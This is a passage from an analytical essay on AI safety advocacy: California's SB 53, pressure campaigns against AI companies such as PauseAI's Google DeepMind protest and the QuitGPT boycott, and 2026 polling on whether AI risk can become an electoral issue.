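SB 1047's failure probably helped SB 53 become law. Newsom commissioned the experts' report because he had vetoed SB 1047, and the report made it easier for him to sign SB 53, which also looked mild in comparison. He probably found SB 53 easier to accept because it was cheaper and had fewer opponents. His stated objection to SB 1047 can't explain his change of mind, since SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

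But SB 53 might have passed without SB 1047. By 2025 the leading companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and a European code of practice included a commitment to produce similar documents, so the law placed little extra burden on them. Wiener might even have won a transparency law in 2024 if he had asked for one then. The fight over SB 1047 may also have strengthened the bill's opponents. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a prominent opponent, later helped to fund Leading the Future.

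In the worked example's terms, SB 1047 seems to have raised the modest law's chances. A proposed ban would not necessarily do the same. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk, so he had to explain his veto and offer an alternative. A ban bill that never got out of committee would not force anyone to do either.

Wiener's concessions have not proved permanent, either. SB 53 does not require outside audits, but all three main bills in Congress provide for someone other than the developer to test its models. The White House has moved faster. Its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

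## Pressure campaigns against AI companies

Some campaigners press companies directly instead of going through lawmakers. In a pressure campaign, they make a company worse off for its conduct until it agrees to a specific demand. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, calls this "private politics" because it does not rely on legislation or law enforcement. Before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, for example, Greenpeace objected to the climate-warming gases in Coca-Cola's drinks machines. It published a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to stick it on the machines. Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gases by the 2004 Athens games.

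### When a company gives in

The basic theory is that a target gives in when the damage it expects from a campaign (the disruption cost) is greater than what it would lose by giving in (the concession cost). Suppose a supermarket thinks a campaign has a 50% chance of costing it $10 million. Its expected loss is $5 million, so it should agree to a change that costs $3 million and refuse one that costs $8 million. Campaigners can improve their chances by threatening more damage or asking for less. The company also has to believe that they will stop if it agrees, since otherwise it would pay both costs.

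The political scientist Joseph Luders developed this theory from the American civil rights movement. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out his predictions for four situations:

| | Conceding is cheap | Conceding is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign does little damage | The target follows local custom | The target resists |
| The campaign does great damage | The target concedes | The target wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

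Turner and De Fazio tested the theory on Northern Ireland in 1968. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced heavy pressure from civil rights marchers and from the loyalists who opposed them, so according to the theory he should have wavered. Instead he resisted throughout and lost his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory needs to include beliefs and emotions. These probably matter at AI companies too, where some executives think advanced AI will do enormous good, or that someone less careful will build it if they stop.

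### Where campaigners can apply pressure

Campaigns can put pressure on a company through its customers. In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it with journalists, and a boycott cut sales at Shell's German petrol stations by 20 to 30%. Shell gave up the plan that June. Baron points out that drivers could easily fill up elsewhere and that the complaint was easy to understand because ordinary people get fined for dumping rubbish.

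Jesse Jackson had less success with the brewer Anheuser-Busch in 1982. He argued that black customers drank 15% of its beer, so black-owned firms should get 15% of its business. But the company already had a good record on minority hiring, and it sent a black vice president to hold press conferences in the cities Jackson visited. Jackson backed down the next year. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail and that people remember the ones that worked. But some companies change their behaviour to avoid becoming targets, and a count of boycotts would miss them.

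People can switch chatbots about as easily as they switch petrol stations, but companies that sell mostly to other businesses are harder to boycott. OpenAI, with its huge consumer audience, is therefore more exposed to boycotts than Anthropic.

Staff can also put pressure on their company. Worker representatives on the board of Shell's German company publicly criticised the dumping plan. Frontier AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so open letters and resignations have more force there than at most employers.

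Investors are a weaker source of pressure. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes how the animal-rights group PETA buys shares in fast-food companies so it can threaten them with a shareholder resolution if private talks fail. Such resolutions can embarrass a company even when they lose. One asking BP to phase out oil and gas production attracted considerable attention with 7% of the vote. But at Google's parent company, Alphabet, the two founders hold about half of the votes, so other shareholders cannot force a change. Ratings may work better than resolutions. According to *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, analysts' ratings of a firm's environmental risk can hurt it financially by changing how investors see it. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, but there is little sign that investors use the grades.

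Campaigners can also pressure a company's business partners. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened forests and indigenous peoples. Citigroup and three other banks responded by adopting common standards called the Equator Principles, which 80 banks in 34 countries followed a decade later. Frontier AI companies depend on cloud providers, chipmakers and large corporate clients, though several of these partners also invest in them.

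Reputation affects all of these groups, and a good reputation can make a company more vulnerable to pressure. Environmentalists praised BP in the late 1990s for accepting that climate change was a problem. Greenpeace then used BP's green image against it when BP wanted to drill in an Alaskan wildlife refuge, and in 2002 BP left the group lobbying to open the refuge. AI companies that advertise their commitment to safety take the same risk.

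### Cage-free eggs

Animal advocates have probably had the most success with corporate pressure campaigns. In about 2012, American campaigners had so little hope of getting hens out of cages that they backed a federal bill for larger cages. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) attributes the bill's defeat to the pork industry. Advocates then concentrated on food companies. They asked each to pledge publicly to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, usually 2025, and campaigned against those that refused. Each pledge made the next easier to win, because companies could see their competitors accepting the same cost.

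Fewer than 50 full-time advocates won cage-free pledges from over 300 American companies between 2015 and 2017, according to Bollard. By June 2025, more than 2,700 companies worldwide had made pledges, and over 1,400 had carried them out. About 45% of American hens were living outside cages, up from about 13% a decade earlier. Bollard works for Open Philanthropy, which funds such campaigns, but the figures on American hens come from the Department of Agriculture.

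How well companies have kept their cage-free egg pledges depends on which pledges are counted. Sarfas (2025) reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that campaigners found companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024. That figure leaves out the large group due in 2025 and gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a giant supermarket. Walmart, Kroger and Target all backtracked on their 2025 pledges. Ohlemeier (2026) reports the campaigners' latest findings on food manufacturers in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*. Hershey and Campbell's had kept their pledges, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had quietly removed theirs.

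Some of the progress is due to legislation. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten American states have banned cages for laying hens or restricted the sale of eggs from them. These laws also seem to affect retail prices. Cage-free eggs cost producers only 19 cents more per dozen, but in 2025 a Target shop in Chicago charged $1.70 more for them. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for the same price as caged ones in Chicago. So it may take a law or years of checking before every company follows through on even a cheap concession.

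### Google DeepMind's testing promises

PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind followed the cage-free approach most closely. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and on whether outsiders such as governments had helped test them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card about three weeks later.

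PauseAI ultimately wants a halt to frontier development, but it asked for much less when it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands: that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model and say when they did the testing. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. It had expected more than 100 people, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), which it wrote beforehand.

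Members also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians that called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories. The organisers picked the one frontier company with its headquarters in Britain. Critics fairly objected that Meta and xAI published less than Google, but those companies had less of a reputation for safety to lose.

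Google denied breaking its promises, and its spokesperson said the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In the spring, the company had refused to tell Fortune whether any government was involved. Google published a model card and safety results for its next major model, Gemini 3, on the day it released the model that November. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside testers of its models, including Gemini 3.

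The campaign therefore partly succeeded, although Google did not publish the exact dates of testing. It is hard to say how much credit PauseAI deserves, because Google had started to change its approach before the protest. In April, after criticism from journalists and AI experts, it added a vague mention of outside testers to the Gemini 2.5 card. But the campaign kept attention on the issue for months after news coverage would normally have faded, and it brought in politicians whom Google had reason to care about.

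### A pause if everyone else pauses

In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for several weeks and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him and fasted for longer. Another activist went on hunger strike in India. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest could not pressure a company, and that campaigners had to get attention by coming every day and "actually being annoying".

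Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop developing more powerful models if the other companies did too. DeepMind told reporters that safety was a priority, and neither company agreed to the strikers' demands. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. His answer was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but it did not commit Google to a pause.

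Trazzi then organised the Stop the AI Race protest of March 2026, which took the same demand to the chief executives of other companies. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. No chief executive made the promise in response.

In principle, a company would give up little by agreeing to this demand, because it would have to stop only if its rivals did. But the protests did very little harm to the companies, which could therefore ignore them. A chief executive might also worry that campaigners would quote the promise back whenever a rival showed signs of slowing down. When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development that September, the summer's hacking incidents were much more likely to have prompted them than a protest of that size.

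### The Midas Project and the subpoenas

The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, mostly works by collecting evidence. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, modelled it on animal-welfare campaigns aimed at companies. In June 2025 it and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of court documents, press reports and statements by former staff. The files covered OpenAI's safety record, its leaders' conduct and its plan to loosen a non-profit board's control over its business. In August the Midas Project organised an open letter asking OpenAI to answer seven questions about the plan. More than 100 people, including Nobel laureates, signed at first, and thousands more signed later.

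OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The non-profit kept formal control and a stake of about 26%, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments. Critics had asked for more, including a limit on investors' profits. OpenAI had already announced in May, before the files came out, that the non-profit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The attorneys general had the legal power to block the plan, so the Midas Project probably had its influence mainly by supplying material to them and the press.

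Meanwhile OpenAI had begun sending subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to its critics. At least seven non-profits received them as part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the restructuring. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted details of the Midas Project's funding and of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also covered private messages about the bill.

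OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that several groups had attacked the restructuring at the same time as Musk, and that the company wanted to know whether he was funding them. This was a reasonable question for the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Messages about a state bill had a much less obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Johnston and Calvin denied that Musk funded their groups.

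Subpoenas can make campaigning harder even for a group with nothing to hide. A small non-profit has to find a lawyer, and its sources may stop talking to it. Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. But the subpoenas also brought OpenAI bad publicity, and its own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that they did not look great.

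In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this. A modest transparency law like SB 53 can help outsiders because a broken promise that would once have been only embarrassing may now be illegal.

### The calls to cancel ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company, a boycott called QuitGPT, had little to do with catastrophic risk. Its organisers began asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions early in 2026, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. The boycott grew very quickly at the end of February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own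 deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled the next day. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. QuitGPT soon claimed that more than a million people had taken part, though its count included those who had only signed up or shared a message. Most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users evidently stayed.

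Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording to the contract against the intentional surveillance of Americans. This was the quickest concession in any of these campaigns, but it was not due to the boycott alone, because OpenAI's own staff and outside lawyers had also objected. Critics doubted that the new wording would restrict the military much. OpenAI kept the contract, and the boycotters did not get Brockman's donation returned.

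### Why a halt is harder to win

Unlike a supermarket that changes its egg supplier, a frontier AI company that stopped training better models might struggle to pay for the computing power it had already ordered. In Luders's terms, the concession cost is so high that campaigners would have to threaten the company's survival to outweigh it. Even a very successful boycott might not do that. The company would more likely make a small concession and then carry on as before.

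Competition between AI companies makes the problem worse. Cage-free campaigners could use one company's pledge to press the next, and no supermarket gained much by holding out. But if OpenAI stopped alone, its customers, staff and investors could move to Anthropic or Google, as many ChatGPT users did in February over a much smaller matter.

Governments are the third obstacle, because they buy AI and want their own countries to lead in it. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A company that halted development to satisfy protesters might face similar treatment. By contrast, when Greenpeace campaigned against Shell, Germany's economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott.

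Companies may be able to get around the problem of rivals by adopting tougher standards together, as Citigroup and other banks did with the Equator Principles. Frontier AI companies are few enough to attempt something similar. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law unless a government approved it, and it would have to include Chinese companies that Western campaigners have little influence over. A campaign for a halt therefore needs governments to act, and pressure on the companies helps mainly if it gets them to support a law or stop lobbying against one.

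### Narrower demands that companies have met

The changes to Google's safety reporting and OpenAI's contract wording were easy for the companies to make and did little to help rivals, and outsiders could verify them by reading a document. Google had already promised to be open about testing, so PauseAI did not need to persuade anyone that openness was a good idea. Other demands of this kind include publishing safety results on the day of release, naming outside testers and protecting whistleblowers.

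Companies can quietly reverse such concessions, as some food manufacturers did with their egg pledges. In response, animal advocates regularly publish lists of which companies have kept their pledges. AI campaigners would have to check far more often, because a frontier company releases several models a year and can skip the safety report for any of them, while a supermarket needs to change its egg supply only once.

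## Whether AI risk can build a mass constituency

Halting frontier AI would require government action, and elected politicians pay most attention to issues that could lose them their seats. AI safety has never had much of a constituency, an organised group that politicians expect to reward or punish them over an issue. Some advocates want to build one, while others think the attempt would damage the public support AI safety already has.

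### Agreement and salience

Most Americans already agree with safety advocates about the general direction of policy. In September 2026, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and only 8% that it was developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was developing too quickly (76% to 54%). But about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

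AI's salience among voters is much lower. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October poll by the same organisation, AP-NORC, on the issues most important to people's vote. The economy came first with 85%, compared with 69% for health care, 64% for the war in Iran and 35% for AI.

That is a respectable figure, but people could name several issues. When voters had to say what had driven their choice, very few named AI. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the November midterm elections that AI was "literally the bottom option" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

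| What people said in autumn 2026 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | 64% |
| AI is among the most important issues in my vote | AP-NORC | 35% |
| Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote | Gallup | 30% |
| AI drove my vote | Cygnal | 1% |

These answers are consistent with one another. A person can want strict rules for AI, care about the issue, and still choose a candidate because of the price of petrol.

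Gun control is the best-known American example of the gap. In 2013, after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate. The usual explanation is that many more opponents than supporters of gun control would vote on that issue alone.

Few politicians worry about the 1% of voters who choose on AI alone, because a group that small can change the result only in very close races. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 3,000 of them choose on AI alone but would otherwise have split evenly. If four-fifths of them back the candidate who favours stricter rules, that candidate gains 1,800 votes on the opponent, enough to change the result only if the margin would otherwise have been under 0.6 percentage points. If 10% of voters chose on AI,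 that threshold would be 6 points. The issue can shift these votes only if the candidates disagree about AI.

### From opinion to constituency

An advocate who claims to speak for a constituency has to persuade a politician that voting a particular way will help them at the next election. Polls alone cannot do this, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without belonging to any organized group. A union branch can fill a town hall the week before a vote, and its members can remember afterwards what the politician did.

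The group also needs to keep the same demand long enough for politicians to learn it and for members to judge politicians by it. Members need to see some wins, because people stop turning up if years of effort seem to change nothing. Some members must also be willing to choose candidates based on the issue, or at least appear willing.

Social Change Lab's June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence lists five ingredients for starting a protest movement: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. At the time, AI safety had no trigger event and no leader comparable to Greta Thunberg.

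The hacking incidents of summer 2026 have since provided something like a trigger event. Social Change Lab also argues that trigger events mostly strengthen movements that already exist. This is a good reason to organise before a disaster, because the industry's lobbyists will be ready to help write the response.

Social Change Lab is less convincing on how a personal story changes policy. It says that activists' anger over the arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom facial recognition software had misidentified, forced San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest.

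Politicians sometimes act on what political scientists call latent opinion, views that nobody yet votes on, because they can imagine how people would react if something went wrong. Wiblin (2026), who works at the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. He thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily if AI risk were the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third. The October poll put AI well below that, but Wiblin expects further incidents to raise its importance suddenly. In the meantime, he urges people to talk to their friends and visit their representatives.

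### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht published his argument in September 2025, two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He accepted that the public was sympathetic to AI safety, but he worried about how an organised movement would affect that sympathy.

Leicht's objection that good policy changes faster than a movement's slogan applies to any single demand, but he cites Britain's Leave campaign as a movement that overcame this problem. It united people who disliked the European Union for very different reasons behind one policy, though its supporters could not transfer that energy to anything else, as UKIP's weak results afterwards showed. Leicht thought AI safety had no goal on that scale. It arguably acquired one the next month, when the Future of Life Institute published its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, a demand as easy to understand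 as leaving the EU.

Leicht adds that without a visible measure of success, supporters could mistake defeats for victories. If protesters persuaded a company to stop releasing its best models, the company might still use them internally to build better ones, and outsiders would find them harder to examine.

Leicht also expects more popular causes to gradually take over the movement, especially in the run-up to a populist presidential election in 2028. The argument about loss of control is complicated, so he expects organisers to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general. Their demands are easier to explain and to meet. He thinks the founders would be left with what he calls an "everything bagel" of commitments.

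His most original point is about astroturfing, or presenting a funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had led the opposition to the ban, and Leicht thinks they succeeded because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the angry callers as hired. PauseAI had also campaigned against the ban, but its role was too small for the ban's supporters to exploit.

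This argument depends on how politicians interpret protests. Leicht says they care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but treat the activists as a sign of what many other people think. Once politicians learn that a donor paid to assemble the activists, they stop treating them as a sign of wider opinion. A clumsy movement could therefore leave AI safety with less influence than it gets from polls today.

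This is a serious risk, but donors' money does not always discredit a movement. Foundations, unions and companies paid for much of the civil-rights movement, yet few politicians could claim that its supporters were not real. Donor funding does the most damage when a movement has little visible public support. A movement that can fill streets and win primaries can survive questions about its funding, but AI safety does not yet have such a movement.

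### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht would prefer separate organisations, each speaking for people with their own stake in AI. His model is Encode, which built a reputation as a youth group and campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Others could represent artists on copyright or workers on labour rules. A group with one narrow cause is harder to capture, and few people will blame safety researchers for its mistakes. Such groups could still apply political pressure in a fight over a particular bill.

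But narrow groups also attract suspicion, as OpenAI's subpoena to Encode showed. Opponents could also make a stronger charge of astroturfing against a group that safety donors had created to speak for parents or artists than against PauseAI, whose goal is clear from its name. Leicht's plan works best with groups that would exist anyway, but these groups have little reason to use their influence on catastrophic risk unless somebody persuades them that it is their problem too.

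### The case for starting with jobs, children and data centres

Alex McCoy, who runs coalition work on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the field's "anti-politics". McCoy argued that Congress will write AI laws in any case, and that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape them. Safety advocates cannot match the industry's money, so they need allies with members.

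McCoy thinks job losses, surveillance and data centres all result from a few investors and executives gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them. On this view, people who fear losing their jobs to AI and people who fear extinction have the same opponents and should want some of the same laws. McCoy also borrows a rule from community organising, that the people an injustice hurts most will fight it hardest.

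John Sherman, a former television producer who is president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants ordinary people to raise AI risk in their own communities, starting from their neighbours' worries about children or a planned data centre. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for online creators, complains that people in AI safety won't try such approaches without proof that they work. Wanting proof is reasonable, but someone has to try these approaches before there can be any.

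The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words. Leicht had warned about this kind of overheated statement, though this one came from someone a moderate organisation had hired.

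Some research supports building a constituency indirectly, through concerns other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses surveys from five countries to argue that everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, mobilise people better than warnings of extinction. Once people care more about AI, politicians face demand for regulation that can also reduce the larger risks. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

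Interviews with voters fit this picture. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job and that he could already picture self-driving trucks going up and down the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). An organiser would find it far easier to get him to a meeting about job losses than to one about alignment.

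Surveys of this kind measure what people find worrying and what they say they would do. They can't show whether someone who joins the movement out of concern for trucking jobs will later support a treaty on superintelligence.

### Carrying the issue or crowding it out

Whether allies help with catastrophic risk depends largely on what would satisfy them. If their remedy also makes a disaster less likely, they get the issue onto the legislative agenda. But if a politician can satisfy them without affecting frontier development, they may crowd out catastrophic risk, because legislatures have limited time and members like to move on once they have passed any AI law.

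| Allies' concern | A remedy that would satisfy many of them | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Retraining, or limits on replacing staff | Small, unless the limits make AI much less profitable |
| Harm to children | Age checks and rules for chatbots | Small, though a new regulator could later do more |
| A data centre nearby | Refusing planning permission | Small if the company builds elsewhere, larger if many places refuse |
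| Unaccountable companies | Outside testing and licensing | Potentially large |

McCoy's emphasis on unaccountable power therefore connects to concerns about catastrophe better than any of the individual grievances does. It leads to laws about how companies develop AI, which people worried about catastrophe need. But it is also the vaguest of the four, and people who are angry at billionaires may be satisfied with a tax instead of those laws.

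Supporters of a broad alliance answer the fear of crowding out by arguing that an issue at the bottom of the public's list of concerns has very little to lose. This is a good reply for public campaigns, but insiders do have something to lose, because officials who now hear about catastrophic risk from experts might come to see "AI safety" as another name for opposition to data centres.

### The walkout of October 2026

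Irreplaceable's national walkout on 20 October was close to a test of McCoy's approach. It had eighteen partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable's sign-up page combined their concerns in one sentence, a refusal to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits.

The organisers' page began with warnings of catastrophic risk from people at the AI companies, including Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. But KQED reported that protesters outside OpenAI's office held signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A couple of signs are thin evidence, but they suggest that at least some of the protesters came about something other than extinction, as Leicht would have predicted.

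Turnout was a bigger problem. Ten people from each partner would have made a crowd of 180, but only about two dozen people came. Protests with a much narrower message had drawn up to a couple of hundred people in the same city in March and hundreds in July. Getting an organisation's members to leave work on a Tuesday takes months of preparation, far longer than adding its logo to a web page, and Irreplaceable was only about two months old.

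One rally can't show how the other sites did, and a walkout in some 50 cities and campuses splits its supporters among them. The organisers also got events under way across the country very quickly. But so far the broad coalition has shown that it can recruit organisations, not that it can recruit people.

### The London marches

PauseAI's marches in Britain have kept to a narrower message. In February 2026 hundreds of people marched in King's Cross, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have offices, and called on the companies to stop developing advanced AI. In November hundreds walked from the BBC to Downing Street, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The speakers asked the government for stricter regulation, which some lawmakers already supported. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights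 had called for an AI law and an independent regulator.

"Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so these reports cannot show whether the movement grew between February and November. Even 900 is a tiny fraction of the 250,000 people who marched in London against nuclear missiles in 1981. ControlAI won its support in Parliament mostly without crowds, but the government felt able to reject its call for a ban.

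### Opposition to data centres

Data centres have produced something much closer to a constituency. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 72% opposed a data centre near them and 21% supported one.

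Politicians have a reason to care about this. Before the election, 61% of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Democrats felt more strongly, but Republicans also disliked such officials by 44% to 14%.

A data centre is easier to organise against than AI risk because residents know where it will stand and which council will decide on it. They can keep the same demand from the first meeting to the last, and if they win, the data centre is not built. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Campaigners against superintelligence have no site to oppose and no equivalent of the planning meeting.

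It is less clear whether these victories improve safety. Residents mostly object to the noise, the water use and the effect on their electricity bills, and a company that meets those objections can still build. If one town refuses, another may accept. Refusals in hundreds of towns could make computing power scarcer and slow American companies' training of new models, but they would not make any particular model less dangerous. Leicht doubts that data-centre moratoriums make good safety policy, and for these reasons he is probably right.

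McCoy and Sherman can answer that the residents now know one another and have beaten a very rich industry. Safety advocates will find it easier to talk to them than to people who have never attended a meeting. There is little sign so far that many residents have taken up the issue of catastrophic risk, though safety advocates have only recently started asking them to.

### Money in the 2026 elections

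The AI industry organized politically before a constituency had formed against it. By spring 2026, Leading the Future, the pro-industry network of political funds, claimed to have raised $140 million. It had reported more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

The main group on the other side was Public First, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026, so the campaign for regulation relied on a frontier AI company for much of its money. Leicht expects opponents to exploit this kind of funding.

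Political spending works partly by frightening people it does not target. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Legislators elsewhere could infer that sponsoring a similar bill might make them targets too. An advocate who asks them to sponsor even a modest bill then has to explain why it is worth risking a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

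The advertisements in that race attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and did not ask New Yorkers to support lighter rules for AI. The industry evidently did not expect to win that argument in public, which fits the polls. Many voters in such a race will not have known that AI was the reason for the spending, so the result reveals little about how they want AI governed.

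### Whether AI decided any vote

AI did not decide the midterms as a whole. Republicans lost mainly because voters were exasperated with President Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy.

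About 1% of voters chose a candidate based on AI, so the issue could have decided only an extremely close race between candidates who clearly disagreed about it. One or two such races may have occurred, but a pollster would struggle to identify them because many other things also change a result by half a point.

Neither party yet has a clear advantage on AI. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Democrats may have an advantage on data centres. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), the advocacy group Climate Power said that an exit poll it published gave Democrats a 21-point lead on the subject among battleground voters. Climate Power has an interest in that finding, and a party can lead on an issue without winning votes from it.

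The local ballot measures are the exception. Voters were deciding directly on AI data centers, so they did not have to rank AI against the economy. This suggests that advocates could get around low salience by putting a question about AI itself on the ballot, as the nuclear freeze movement did with its demand for a freeze, although those votes did not bind Congress.

Voters who had not based their vote on AI still wanted something done about it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, found that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than anger about any one thing AI had done. An organiser could turn that feeling into support for almost any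 demand, including one unrelated to catastrophic risk.

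## Working with child-safety groups

Child-safety groups already have the kind of constituency that AI safety lacks. In 2026 California's legislature passed Adam's Law, a bill about children's use of chatbots that its sponsors named after Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself. The vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk would like some of that support for laws on frontier models.

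### What each side offers

A politician can meet Adam Raine's parents and hear what ChatGPT told their son, but superintelligence does not exist yet, so it has no victims to meet. Protecting children is also popular in both parties, so a legislator takes little risk by supporting it.

Child-safety groups have lobbying experience too. Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that some of the technology lobbyists she faces have been building relationships for 15 years, while Encode has been lobbying for only a couple. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews films and apps for families, was lobbying on children's technology long before ChatGPT was released.

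The two sides also face the same opponents, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all train advanced models and offer chatbots that teenagers use. Many child-safety advocates regret how long politicians took to act on social media. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, appealed to that regret in pressing for laws on deepfakes, saying Congress had "missed the boat on social media". AI safety advocates similarly argue that politicians should act before a disaster.

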